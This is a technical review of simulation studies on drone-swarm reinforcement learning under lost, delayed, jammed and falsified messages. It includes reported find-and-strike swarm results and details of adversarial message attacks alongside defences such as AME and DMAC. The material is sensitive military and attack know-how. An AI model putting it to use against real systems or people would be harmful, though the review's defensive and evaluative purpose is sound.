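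A better explanation for the rise is that the policy receives the current loss rate as an input. In the dropout version, the rate reached 60% after a third of the training and presumably stayed there. It was near zero only at the start, when the policy could do very little. A loss rate of 50% or 75% is therefore closer to most of this policy's training than a rate of zero. A simple test would be to keep all the links up but set the input to 75%. If success still rose, the input would be responsible. This explanation fits plain MAPPO less well, since it trained with the rate always at zero, but its rise of 8 points is small enough to be noise.

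Jiang offers another explanation as plausible but not established. Training with missing links may make each drone act more decisively and depend less on its teammates, which may simply be a better way to reach the objective. This could explain why the dropout policy beats plain MAPPO, but not why the same trained policy improves as more links fail, unless messages from teammates still interfere with its decisions.

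The rule-based controller is the most useful comparison because its perfect score shows that the mission hardly requires communication. With perfect links, 86% of its drones survived, the same share as for the dropout policy, which counts against Jiang's suggestion that its success comes with lower survival. The learned policies failed mostly because they had not learned the task well. None succeeded until Jiang changed the reward, added the direction of the objective to the inputs and lowered the required share of drones from 50% to 30%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a competent learned swarm would cope with lost links.

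The full UC-PSRO method also adds adjustable weights on goals such as speed and survival, which an operator could change without retraining, and self-play through policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO trains the drones and their opponent in turn, and each new policy learns to beat a mixture of the other side's policies so far. With both additions, the method succeeded in at most 1% of missions. Adding the goal weights alone had nearly the same effect, so self-play was not the only cause of the failures.

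Jiang tested whether self-play makes a drone policy harder to exploit by freezing the policy, training an opponent against it from scratch and recording the opponent's reward. That reward was −0.39 ± 1.08 against plain MAPPO and +0.24 ± 0.31 against the self-play policy, where lower is better for the drones. The difference is well within the noise. An earlier version of the experiment had shown a roughly tenfold advantage for self-play, but it disappeared once the reward no longer encouraged both policies to stay away from the objective. The result does not settle whether self-play helps, because the new opponents had only 80 training updates and a drone policy that almost never completes its mission leaves little to exploit.

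### When a message arrives late

A late message can do more harm than a missing one because the receiver treats it as current. Suppose drone 2 reports the vehicle in the northern sector and the report reaches drone 3 several seconds later. Drone 3 turns north, towards a place the vehicle has already left. Without the report, it would have kept searching its own sector.

Gao and colleagues designed a method for handling delayed messages. In their simulations, no messages are lost, but each arrives one to five steps late, and the receiver is not given the length of the delay. The method scores each possible sender using a communication gain and a delay cost. The communication gain is the expected return with the sender's message minus the expected return without it. The delay cost is the information gap from their bound on lost return. An agent requests messages only from teammates whose predicted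 gain exceeds the weighted delay cost. The sender includes a forecast of its own observations for the next five steps so that the message is still useful when it arrives. The receiver gives more weight to messages with high scores.

The method is only loosely connected to the bound, because training replaces the policy's own action probabilities with ones derived from a critic. The version of the bound that covers this adds two error terms, which can be large if the critic and the policy disagree.

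Gao and colleagues' method still won 82% of battles on the StarCraft map MMM2 with delays of mostly three to five steps, compared with 89% with no delay. The best of seven comparison methods, TGCNet, fell from 84% to 59%. On a map where ten units rely on a single scout to find the target, increasing the delays from mostly one or two steps to mostly three to five reduced the method's win rate from 92% to 73% and TGCNet's from 66% to 45%. Delay hurt the method more where the team depended on one member's messages, and the same pattern appeared with lost messages in HearSee.

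The method's lead over the others is less informative than its own decline. Five of the seven comparison methods assume instant messages. Gao and colleagues had to rebuild the sixth, and they ran the seventh, DACOM, without the module that sets how long to wait for messages. All averages come from four random seeds.

Agents trained with the short delays were also tested with the long ones, on a task where eight agents spread out over eight landmarks. Their average reward fell from −1.70 to −1.93. Agents trained with the long delays scored −1.89, so training with the right delays helped very little here. This result is encouraging for moderate shifts in delay, although both sets of delays had the same upper limit of five steps.

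None of these comparisons includes a team that receives no messages, so they cannot show whether a late message is worse than none. The closest evidence is from Gao and colleagues, who removed received messages one at a time and used the critic to re-estimate the team's future reward. Removing messages with a positive score lowered the estimate by 0.076 in a pursuit task and 0.109 on the scout map. Removing the others raised it by 0.013 and 0.018 respectively, so by the critic's estimate the agents would have been slightly better off without them. Some of those messages may have been unhelpful even if they had arrived on time.

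### Waiting for messages

A drone can avoid acting on old information by waiting for a new message, but it has to do something while it waits. In the simulations in *VIL2C* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), each agent continues with its previous action. When four agents chased two faster ones, two methods that used communication with a fixed waiting time did worse than MAPPO without communication. The fixed wait took up 30% of the available time, and may have hurt those teams more than the age of the messages did.

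Zhang and colleagues' own method decides at each step whether to go on waiting:

1. When a message arrives, the agent recalculates the probabilities of its possible actions.
2. It measures how undecided it is by the entropy of those probabilities. Two equally likely actions give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47.
3. If the entropy is below a set threshold, the agent acts and tells its teammates to stop sending.
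4. Otherwise it waits for the next message, up to a maximum time.

Senders give more bandwidth and power to the messages most likely to change the receiver's decision, so that these arrive sooner. On three SMACv2 scenarios, the full method won 55%, 42% and 48% of battles. Without the stopping rule it won 35%, 32% and 28%, and without the allocation of bandwidth and power it won 28%, 26% and 41%. Removing the allocation therefore lowered the win rate more in the first two scenarios, while removing the stopping rule lowered it more in the third.

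The stopping rule relies on the network's confidence, which can be high even when the network is wrong, especially in conditions absent from its training. If no messages arrive, a drone whose confidence stays low would wait the maximum time before every decision, and Zhang and colleagues found that performance falls when this maximum is too long.

Learned waiting times go back to *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2022), whose results are now mainly of historical interest. A separate network chose how long to wait based on the agent's observations and the recent delays on each link. It could also choose not to wait and use the last messages received. In a pursuit task with average delays from 10% to 90% of a decision step, DACOM got more reward than methods that ignored delay. Once the average delay exceeded 70% of a step, it did about as well as a team that did not communicate. Yuan and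 colleagues also report that methods that ignored delay could do worse than that team. DACOM had learned when messages were no longer worth waiting for, which is useful even if it brings no extra reward.

### What the remedies cost when links are good

Operators will also use a swarm in good radio conditions, so a remedy for lost messages should not make the swarm perform worse in those conditions. The evidence that remedies meet this requirement is uneven.

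| Remedy | What engineers change | Effect with good links |
|---|---|---|
| Message dropout | Delete messages at random during training | Success of 35% against 27%, and 71% against 36%, in Jiang's two runs |
| Memory | Give the policy a network that stores information from earlier steps | No separate measurement in these studies |
| Prediction | Train a second network to estimate missing observations | Practically none in Kafadar and colleagues' tests |
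| Waiting rule | Let each agent decide how long to wait for messages | No advantage for DACOM with delays under 10% of a step; a fixed timer lowered the reward of one method at about 10% |

Prediction has the clearest result because true messages replace the estimates whenever they arrive, so the predictor has no influence on the policy when links are perfect. Prediction takes extra computation, since every drone has to run a model of the whole team. The forecasts in Gao and colleagues' method can likewise be switched off when there is no delay.

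Message dropout changes the policy itself, so it has no such safeguard. Its better scores in Jiang's experiment do not prove that it has no drawbacks, because plain MAPPO was a weak baseline and the dropout policy did worse with perfect links than with poor ones. If it did worse because it lacked practice with perfect links, mixing all loss rates throughout training, as the original MARO experiments did, might avoid this.

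Memory lets a policy keep using information from earlier messages. After a message about drone 2's position and velocity, for example, the policy can continue to account for drone 2 for a while. It learns to do this only if it helps in training. When every message arrives on time, the latest one already contains what the policy needs, so remembering earlier ones adds little reward. Memory is therefore usually combined with message dropout during training, and the studies here do not separate the two effects.

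### The assumption that links fail one at a time

Nearly all of these tests model failures as unrelated to one another. Kafadar and colleagues drop messages at random at each step, Jiang deletes each link independently, and Gao and colleagues draw a new delay for every link at every step. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, delay depends on distance and on how the sender divides its bandwidth and power, and there is no outside interference.

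Random message loss causes only short silences. At ten steps a second and a loss rate of 80%, a link is silent for less than half a second on average, and the chance that it stays silent for a full minute is 0.8⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. A predictor or memory that can bridge half a second will look robust in such a test, but the result doesn't show how it would do after a minute. The runs with no messages at all are more relevant to sustained jamming, and MARO's HearSee team collapsed in them. However, those runs cut off every agent for the entire mission, while real interference may isolate part of a swarm for part of the time.

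Jiang's simulator includes two jammers that cut every link in a fixed area, but the experiments vary only the random losses. The difference matters particularly for relaying, because when links fail at random, messages can still take spare paths through other drones. Jamming cuts neighbouring links together, so a drone in the affected area loses its relays, and those spare paths, along with its direct links.

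## Simulation studies of policies that learn to avoid jamming

Jamming cuts neighbouring links together because of what happens at the receiver. Besides the wanted signal, a receiver picks up everything else on the same channel: transmissions between other drones, any jamming, and background noise. Whether it can recover the message depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio,

SINR = S / (I + J + N).

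The signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) is S/(I + J + N), where S is the received power of the wanted signal, I that of other friendly transmissions, J that of the jamming and N that of the noise. The link can carry at most log₂(1 + SINR) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. With no interference or jamming and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 10. It falls to about 1 when the jamming is as strong as the signal, and to about 0.14 when the jamming is ten times as strong. A radio that sends at a fixed rate needs a minimum SINR, below which the receiver loses whole messages.

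Received power falls with distance, roughly as the inverse square in open air. Two drones flying side by side are about equally far from a jammer, so they receive about the same interference and tend to lose incoming messages at the same moment. The loss lasts as long as the jammer keeps transmitting and the drones stay near it. Jamming interferes only at the receiver, so a drone that can no longer receive messages may still be able to send them to teammates farther from the jammer. Halving the distance between two drones quadruples the power of the signal between them, so jamming may shorten the range of a link without ending it.

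Links can also fail together without a jammer. In *A Spatiotemporal Graph Reasoning Approach for Pursuit-Evasion Game With Communication Limits*, Yang, Du and colleagues describe how dense city buildings obstruct the signals between drones that are trying to encircle a target. This obstruction lowers S rather than raising J as a jammer does.

### The same loss rate in two forms

Suppose the interference around drones 2 and 3 in the five-drone search is strong enough to block every signal they receive. Each loses its four incoming links, so 8 of the team's 20 one-way links (40%) are down. The table compares this with a simulator that runs ten steps a second and deletes each link independently with a probability of 40% at every step.

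| | Independent loss | Jamming around drones 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of links down | 40% | 40% |
| Drone 3 hears no teammate in a given step | 2.6% of steps | Every step |
| Drone 3 hears no teammate for a full second | About 1 chance in 10¹⁶ | Certain while the jamming lasts |
| Drone 2's message reaches drone 3 directly or through one relay | About 90% of steps | Never |

In Kafadar and colleagues' matrix C, every off-diagonal entry is 0.6 under independent loss. Under jamming, rows 2 and 3 are all zeros and the other rows stay at 1. A study that reports only "40% loss" could be describing either case.

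Jamming also creates a problem that random message loss rarely does. Drones 2 and 3 can still send messages to drones 1, 4 and 5 but cannot receive any, and their messages may not show this. If drone 1 announces that it is taking over the southern sector, drone 2 misses the announcement and keeps searching there.

Unlike random message loss, which is the same whatever the drones do, jamming depends on the channel a drone uses, how strongly its teammates transmit and where it flies. A policy that controls any of these can therefore learn to avoid some of it. Two simulation studies from December 2025 trained policies to do this.

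### Choosing a channel and a power level

In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) used QMIX to train 5 or 10 agents. Each agent is a transmitter with its own receiver, and none flies or carries out a mission. At every step, an agent chooses one of a few channels and a power level. It observes the total power on each channel at its receiver, its previous choice and the reward that followed. The reward is the link's throughput, log₂(1 + SINR), minus a penalty for interfering with other agents. During training, QMIX's mixing network also receives the jammer's state.

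The jammer is reactive, meaning that it responds to the transmissions it detects. It occupies one channel at a time, and it stays or moves on with fixed probabilities that depend on whether it detects enough power in that channel.

To see how much room for improvement remained, Abolhassani and colleagues calculated what an ideal coordinator could achieve if it always knew the jammer's state. The test had ten agents, and no two could usefully share a channel. With ten channels, the coordinator has nine agents transmit at full power and one transmit on the jammed channel, at a power too low to trigger the jammer. With four channels, three agents transmit at full power, one transmits at low power and six stay silent. Having four channels instead of ten therefore lowers the best possible average throughput by at least 60%, even if no agent makes a mistake.

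The trained agents performed nearly as well as the ideal coordinator when channels were plentiful. With four channels, the gap widened and training took longer. Abolhassani and colleagues plot these gaps but do not quantify them, and their abstract's claim that the agents nearly match the ideal applies only to the easier cases. They attribute the wider gap to the difficulty of sharing so few channels and of predicting what the jammer will do. A run without a jammer would have separated the two causes, but the study does not include one.

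A further test used four channels, let distant agents share a channel, and added random variation in signal strength. It compared QMIX with two simple rules. One keeps a running average of the reward on each channel and adds a bonus for channels it has rarely tried. The other stays on a channel while transmission goes well, and otherwise moves to the quietest one. QMIX did better than both, by more than 50% with 10 agents.

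The lead was smaller with 5 agents, although the jammer was the same. This suggests that much of the gain came from agents avoiding one another, which neither rule is designed to coordinate. Abolhassani and colleagues also report that the jammer hit the QMIX agents less often, so avoiding teammates probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

The simulation treats each transmitter and its receiver as one agent, so the transmitter always has the receiver's latest measurements. This makes the task easier than it would be in flight, where the receiver would have to send those measurements back over a radio link that the jammer could also disrupt.

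### Choosing a position

In the other study, *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), five simulated drones fly while relaying messages between five pairs of moving ground vehicles in an area 120 metres square. Two jammers transmit constantly from fixed positions. At each step, a drone stays put or moves in one of six directions, and picks one of three power levels. The slower of the two hops, vehicle to drone or drone to vehicle, sets the data rate for a pair. The reward combines total throughput, a bonus for spreading out and sharing the work, and penalties for collision risk and energy use.

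Nguyen and colleagues compared the learned policy with random movement and several versions of a rule that sends each drone to the midpoint of the nearest pair of vehicles while keeping drones apart. They report a throughput gain over such rules of about 50% in the abstract, but "above 150% and nearly 200%" in the results. If the results figures are percentages of a rule's throughput, the lower one is consistent with the abstract, but nearly 200% would be a gain of almost 100%. The learned policy also had almost no collision penalty.

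All of these results come from one training run with one random seed. Jiang's two runs showed that results can change greatly with the seed alone, so a single run is weak evidence for the size of any gain. None of the comparison rules accounts for jammers, so the study doesn't show that learning avoids interference better than a hand-written rule for avoiding it.

Nguyen and colleagues' main finding is that the drones moved away from the jammers early in training and moved closer again later. Moving away reduced interference but also took the drones away from the vehicles, which lowered throughput. Throughput rose when they moved closer again. The reward has no term for distance to a jammer, so the behaviour emerged from the other goals. The reversal is a change between earlier and later policies, not a manoeuvre that a trained drone performs in flight.

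Nguyen and colleagues interpret the return as a calculated risk. Their training schedule may have contributed, since it gradually shifted the reward weights from safety towards performance. Early in training, the drones may have kept their distance partly because the reward then favoured staying apart from one another. Retraining with constant weights would help separate these explanations.

### What a policy can learn from a jammer with a fixed rule

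A relay drone in this study has no direct information about the jammers. It observes its own position, its energy, how long it has stayed in place, the relative positions of the nearest vehicles, and the strength of its channels to them. In the simulator, channel strength depends only on distance, so interference does not affect it. The policy can account for the jammers only by associating certain places with low rewards.

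If someone moved the jammers after training, these inputs would stay the same for the same flight, so the drones would choose the same actions as before and keep avoiding places that were now clear. The drones learned a good set of positions for one arrangement of jammers. Those positions could be useful if the arrangement is known and permanent, but the drones did not learn to find and avoid interference in general.

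The QMIX agents are better placed because they measure the power on each channel. An agent that has learned to leave a channel with strong interference might do so under many kinds of jamming. However, it may also have learned the patterns of one particular jammer, which could mislead it against a different one.

A policy trained against one jammer can do worse than chance against another. In an invented example with two channels, a jammer that has just hit a transmission moves to the other channel 80% of the time. A policy trained against it learns to stay on the same channel after being jammed, and its next message gets through 80% of the time. Against a jammer that stays 80% of the time, the same policy succeeds only 20% of the time. Choosing a channel at random would succeed half the time against either jammer.

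Neither study tests a jammer unlike the one in training. Abolhassani and colleagues vary the number of agents and channels, and Nguyen and colleagues keep their two jammers in the same positions. A simple test would be to freeze the policy, change the jammer's behaviour or position in small steps, and record the throughput at each step. This would show how performance degrades as the jammer becomes less familiar. Abolhassani and colleagues list learning jammers and several simultaneous jammers as future work. They also describe an option to continue training during use, in which agents upload their experience to a server and receive new network weights. These updates need a working link to the server, which jamming may have cut.

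Other researchers have begun to simulate more capable opponents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *基于时空频谱感知的无人机群电磁对抗智能决策*, trained a version of MAPPO for drones that communicate, scout and jam while facing what they call an intelligent opponent. The network has a memory meant to help it predict the opponent's strategy. They report clear gains over other algorithms in controlling the radio spectrum and avoiding channel conflicts. But their abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention tests against opponents absent from training, so here too it is unclear whether the policy would work against an unfamiliar opponent.

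The agents in both December studies also choose actions without needing messages from one another, so neither study covers the problem that drones 2 and 3 had in the five-drone search. Jamming lowers the throughput the agents are rewarded for, but it does not hide a teammate's position or report from them. High throughput may help a policy that depends on such messages, but neither study connected the two and measured whether a swarm finished its task.

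### The reported 100% kill rate of HG-STR

In May and June 2026, news outlets reported that Chinese researchers had developed a drone swarm that destroyed 100% of its targets under jamming. The source is *面向局部观测与通信受限下的察打一体自主决策方法* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University in the journal *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*. It presents heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning (HG-STR), a method for drones that search several areas and strike what they find.

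Each drone keeps a graph centred on itself, with separate node types for drones, moving targets and search areas. A memory keeps information from earlier steps when observations stop, and a learned filter selects which of its teammates' messages to use. The network then assigns the drone to an object and decides how much of its resources to commit. According to *中國開發出無人機蜂群作戰｢團滅｣算法 6.6毫秒決策殺傷率達100%*, a report by the Hong Kong news outlet HK01, the memory lets a drone that has lost contact retain its teammates' last positions and the places where it last saw targets.

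Zhang, Fu and colleagues report in their abstract that 94% of tasks succeeded when the drones' communication radius was extremely short. Task completion was 37.14% better than with traditional rule-based algorithms, though the abstract doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. All the results come from simulation. The abstract's claims are more modest than those in the headlines, and it mentions neither a jammer nor a 100% kill rate.

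The 100% kill rate comes from the press coverage. IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* describes a test in which 10 drones found and destroyed all their targets in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres. HK01 reports both a 96% success rate and a 100% kill rate, and links the kill rate to a severely restricted communication radius. If both figures describe the same runs, "success" must require more than destroying the targets. But they may come from different runs, since DonanımHaber's *Çin’den savaş alanını değiştirebilecek algoritma* reports the 100% for only some scenarios.

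A short communication radius resembles jamming more closely than independent message loss does. Drones that drift apart lose contact until they meet again, so a policy has to cope with long silences. But a fixed radius is the same everywhere on the map, whereas a real jammer reduces range by an amount that depends on the receiver's position. The range can also change suddenly when the jammer switches on, and one drone may hear another that cannot hear it. The 94% result is therefore evidence about sparse communication in a simulator, and only indirect evidence about jamming. It would be stronger evidence if the drones had trained with a longer radius than the one in the test, but the abstract does not state whether they did.

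Press reports also emphasize that HG-STR makes a decision in 6.6 milliseconds, a large practical advantage over optimization methods that take seconds. HK01 adds that the policy was trained on small scenarios and then worked in larger ones without retraining. This is a useful test of whether the policy can handle a change in team size, but it doesn't test a different kind of interference.

DroneXL, a trade news site, is very sceptical of the perfect score and points out that weather, deception and damaged sensors degrade such results in practice. Theatrum Belli's *Des chercheurs chinois publient un algorithme revendiquant un taux d’élimination* adds that nobody has independently validated the figures. DonanımHaber reports that the researchers plan to run flight tests next.

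## Simulation tests with false messages

A drone can detect that a message is missing, but a false message arrives on time and in the right format, so the policy uses it like any other. Whether software could detect false messages depends on what the messages contain.

### Messages with no agreed meaning

The drones in some swarms exchange quantities with a fixed meaning, such as position and speed, which software can check against physical limits. If drone 2 reports that it moved 500 metres in one second, drone 3 can reject the report without any other information.

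Many learned swarm policies develop their own message format during training. One part of the network learns to turn a drone's observations into a short list of numbers, called a vector, and another part learns to act on the vectors it receives. Training rewards only the team's result, so nobody assigns a meaning to each number, and a number may not stand for any single thing. If someone changes (0.31, −1.20, 0.77) to (0.35, −0.90, 0.77), the altered vector looks as ordinary as the original. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* that neither agents nor humans can recover the original meaning from such messages. Software can check whether a vector resembles those from training, but a vector that passes can still misrepresent the current situation.

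Song and colleagues propose hyperdimensional symbolic messages, a format that software can decode into statements about objects and their properties. Software could then check whether a message is plausible, but their robustness tests don't include such a check. With the format alone, success under the strongest single-step attack fell only from 100% to 92.7% in Hallway, a small-team task, but from 67.2% to 18.6% on a StarCraft map.

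### Outsiders and compromised members

An outsider with a transmitter can try to send messages in drone 2's name or change real ones on the way. Message authentication prevents this. Each drone attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver discards any message whose code doesn't match.

A captured drone, or one running altered software, has a valid key, so its false messages carry correct codes. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) notes that encryption doesn't prevent this either, because an attacker who has hacked an agent can alter its messages before it sends them. Such a drone can be hard to spot, and *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) describes a compromised teammate that keeps acting while appearing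 functional. A drone that has not been compromised also sends false content if it passes on a spoofed position.

### How much the victim and the moment matter

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) looked for the worst case in *Finding the Weakest Link*. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole system, including the trained networks, and can intercept and alter some of the messages one agent receives. The agents had no defences. Authentication would block this attacker unless they also had the keys or controlled the senders.

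The study covers five simulated tasks with 3 to 20 agents. The largest drop occurred in a traffic task in which up to 20 cars cross four junctions and share everything they observe. Undisturbed runs averaged 0.14 collisions. When the attacker altered messages in about three quarters of the steps, collisions rose to 22 and the reward fell from −28.2 to −261.1.

Four of the attacks on this task altered randomly chosen messages in the same way and differed only in how they chose the victim and when to attack. All four changed the victim's decision in at least 96% of the attacked steps, but at the highest attack rate the reward ranged from −29.2, almost the normal value, to −261.1. The share of decisions that an attack changes is a poor measure of the damage, because a car that brakes on an empty road loses a little time, while one that enters an occupied crossing causes a collision.

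The choice of which messages to alter mattered less. Altering the most influential messages had an effect similar to or greater than altering random ones in 29 of 30 scenarios, but many of those were near ties. One of the clearer differences was in a hunting task with a normal reward of 35.6, where the reward fell to 17.1 when the most influential messages were altered and to 20.8 when random ones were. In a shorter version of the paper, Standen and colleagues report that their full method had the greatest impact in half of the scenarios, with a mean improvement of 42% over the other attacks in those scenarios.

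Standen and colleagues also attacked RIAL, an older method in which agents learn to choose from a small set of fixed messages. The effects were mostly small. In the same traffic task, collisions rose from 0.16 to at most 0.67. A small change to one of these fixed messages may not alter the receiver's response. Learned messages may also be harder to check, but that would not have mattered here because none of these agents checked messages. Standen and colleagues suggest replacing each incoming message with the nearest valid one, so that an attacker would have to substitute one valid message for another, but they did not test this defence.

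Some attacks helped the team. In a navigation task with shared observations, altering messages in a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. This could not have happened if the agents had already been choosing the best actions. Standen and colleagues accept that the result contradicts their assumption that the agents were well trained, so some of the measured losses may also reflect weak training.

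### An early filter and an attacker that adapted to it

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) studied a compromised team member instead of an outsider. The results are dated, but they show a problem that any learned filter may have. One team member acts normally but sends false messages. A separate network learns to make these messages as harmful as possible, without access to the other agents' networks. In a task with three hunting agents, the return fell by 40% in one version and 33% in another. Random noise at the start of the attacker's training had no obvious effect.

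As a defence, Xue and colleagues trained a filter made of two networks. The first estimates which messages are false, and the second reconstructs what they should have contained. The filter learned from labelled examples of this attacker's messages and restored the return to near normal. When they froze the filter and let the attacker train again, the return fell by about 30% and 20%.

They next trained the filter against a growing collection of attackers, using the PSRO scheme that Jiang later used for self-play. This raised the expected return from the 40.7 achieved with a single training attacker to 41.8 in one version of the task, and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the other.

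The filter also worked when two members of a four-agent team sent false messages, although it took much longer to train. Each honest member had two compromised teammates and only one honest one. Labelled examples can therefore make up for the lack of an honest majority, but only against attackers similar to those in the examples.

### Acting on a consensus among small groups of messages

The defence by Sun and colleagues, called Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), does not need examples of attacks and doesn't try to identify the false messages. It also dates from 2022, and newer studies still use it for comparison. It works as follows:

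1. In training, where all messages are honest, an agent receives a random subset of k messages at each step and learns to act on those alone.
2. In use, the software forms every possible subset of k messages from those that arrive, and runs the policy once on each.
3. If the actions are separate options, such as left and right, the agent takes the one that most subsets chose. If they are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each component.

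Suppose a drone receives nine messages and two of them are false.

| Messages per subset, k | Possible subsets | Subsets with no false message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 42% |

For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be free of false messages, so k can be 1 or 2 here but not 3. If n messages arrive and C are false, the condition is

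C(n − C, k) > ½ · C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The median then lies between the lowest and highest values that the clean subsets produce, whatever the false messages contain.

An action within that range is not always safe. Sun and colleagues give the example of a car for which honest messages suggest 40 or 50 miles an hour, so 45 is fine too. But if some subsets of honest messages would lead a drone to steer left around a tower and others would lead it to steer right, the range also includes flying straight at the tower.

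When the actions are separate options, a majority of clean subsets is not enough, because the clean subsets may produce different actions. With k = 2, 15 of the 36 subsets contain a false message. If the 21 clean ones split evenly between three actions, each gets 7 votes, and a fourth action can win with the other 15. The guarantee requires the winning action to have at least 16 votes, so that at least one clean subset must have produced it. Software can check this count at every step, but the threshold is correct only if the designer has assumed the right number of false messages.

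The method cannot tolerate false messages from half or more of the senders. With nine messages, it can withstand four false ones if k is 1, but only two if k is 2. Like the filtering rule for rule-based swarms, it relies on redundancy. This guarantee applies to single actions, but Sun and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the total reward. For continuous actions, these bounds depend on how smoothly the environment responds.

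The tests used k = 2 and teams of nine and ten agents that collected food or managed stock. With one or two false messages, AME's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, AME still did better than undefended agents. Under the strongest attacks, the undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that never communicated. Messages in these tasks followed a fixed protocol, but AME was also robust in an image-recognition task with learned messages.

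### What the consensus costs

AME's policy never combines more than k messages in one decision. In the five-drone search, drone 3 receives four messages, which form six pairs. If one message is false, only three pairs contain only true messages. AME needs more than half, so k has to be 1. The policy can then respond to drone 2's position or drone 5's, but it cannot plan a route that depends on both, and voting afterwards does not produce such a plan.

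AME's effect on performance without an attack varies widely. When Song and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, added AME to an existing communication method, the agents succeeded in only 5.3% of runs in one version of Hallway and 3.6% in another. They explain that every message is essential in such small teams. In a StarCraft battle with nine units, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* that AME slightly raised the win rate without an attack, from 81.2% to 82.2%. Overlap between messages seems to matter more than their number, because nine units in one battle probably observe much of the same situation, and a few messages may contain most of the information in all of them.

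Computation is a smaller drawback. With k = 2, the policy must run 36 times per decision for nine messages and 1,176 times for 49. Sampling only some of the subsets reduces the number of runs but weakens the guarantee. In the food task, even using one random pair of messages gave much better results under attack than no defence. Since a single pair involves no vote, part of AME's protection must come from using fewer messages.

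### Training a team to rely on more links

A team that depends on a few busy links is vulnerable to false messages on those links. Ma and colleagues found that in T2MAC, a method in which agents learn whom to message, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DMAC, trains a second network to cut communication links. This network's reward is higher when the team does badly and when few links are cut, so it learns to cut the links the team needs most. The team's communication is then retrained while the network keeps cutting links, which pushes the agents to use other links. In the StarCraft task, the busiest link's frequency of use fell from 47.3 to 42.5 and the least busy link's rose from 8.2 to 15.2, while the average hardly changed.

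The table shows win rates in that task. The learned attack uses a network trained to find the most harmful messages, and the other attack replaces the real messages with random but valid ones.

| Team | No attack | Learned attack | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, no defence | 81.2% | 27.8% | 32.1% |
| With AME | 82.2% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| With Xue and colleagues' filter | 80.9% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
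| With DMAC | 83.7% | 60.4% | 69.9% |

DMAC also did best on the other three tasks, even though its training removes messages but never falsifies them. Under the learned attack, 63% to 70% of its runs succeeded, compared with 30% to 46% without a defence. A likely explanation is that an agent that can do without any one message is also harder to mislead with one.

The comparison with AME is less clear. The main text does not give the number of messages the attacks altered, so AME's guarantee may not have applied. T2MAC agents also message only selected teammates, which may leave AME with few messages to vote on. The win rates have no error margins. DMAC has no guarantee, and a team that uses its links more evenly could still fail if several members sent false messages together.

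### A trust filter added after training

AME and DMAC both require a new or retrained policy. *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) presents a filter that works with an existing policy and tests the filter on three simulated drones. The drones fly in a V formation in two dimensions, under a MAPPO policy trained with perfect communication.

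The filter first records 100 normal flights. For each incoming message, it calculates features such as how much the sender's data has changed since the last step and whether the sender's movement matches its reported speed. An anomaly detector compares these features with those from the normal flights. If a message looks unusual, the filter replaces its data with an average of recent values.

Rudzītis and Chiumento simulated three faults in 10%, 20% or 30% of messages:

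| Fault | What the receiver gets | Reduction in formation error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Values with random errors | 9.5% |
| Offset | Values with the same error each time | 6.8% |
| Freezing | An old value repeated | 3.8% |

The average reduction was only 6.8%, although the detector had a nearly perfect score of 0.999 on F1, which combines missed faults and false alarms. The detector can identify a wrong value but cannot supply the right one, and an average of past positions lags behind a moving teammate. The policy may also have had little need for its teammates' messages, in which case correcting them would help little. Each drone already has its own position relative to its assigned place in the formation, and the faults do not affect that information.

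This filter can work in a team of three because it compares each sender with its own past behaviour. AME cannot give a guarantee for a team this small, because each drone receives only two messages and one false message would be half of them. But Rudzītis and Chiumento tested only simple faults and left attackers who imitate normal behaviour to future work. Xue and colleagues' experience suggests that the filter could perform much worse against such attackers.

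### When honest messages lose their majority

Sun and colleagues justify assuming an honest majority by arguing that an attacker needs resources for each link and that hardware faults usually affect only a few. Newer defences make similar assumptions. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has agents compare copies of the same information received by different routes, and assumes that only a limited number are false. It protects the network parameters that agents exchange during training, not messages in flight. *BARD-MARL* (2026) scores traffic-light controllers for suspicious behaviour and can then cut their links, but its controlled tests assume a known share of compromised controllers.

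Losing messages can eliminate the honest majority even if no more messages are falsified. In the table, the drone again has nine incoming messages, two of them false, but now loses only honest ones.

| Honest messages lost | Messages left | Clean subsets, k = 1 | Clean subsets, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 78% | 58% |
| 1 | 8 | 75% | 54% |
| 2 | 7 | 71% | 48% |
| 5 | 4 | 50% | 17% |

The guarantee for continuous actions no longer holds once two honest messages are lost with k = 2, or five with k = 1. Random loss also removes false messages, but if each of the nine messages independently has a 75% chance of being lost and k = 2, then in about 21% of steps at least one false message arrives and the honest messages don't outnumber the false ones.

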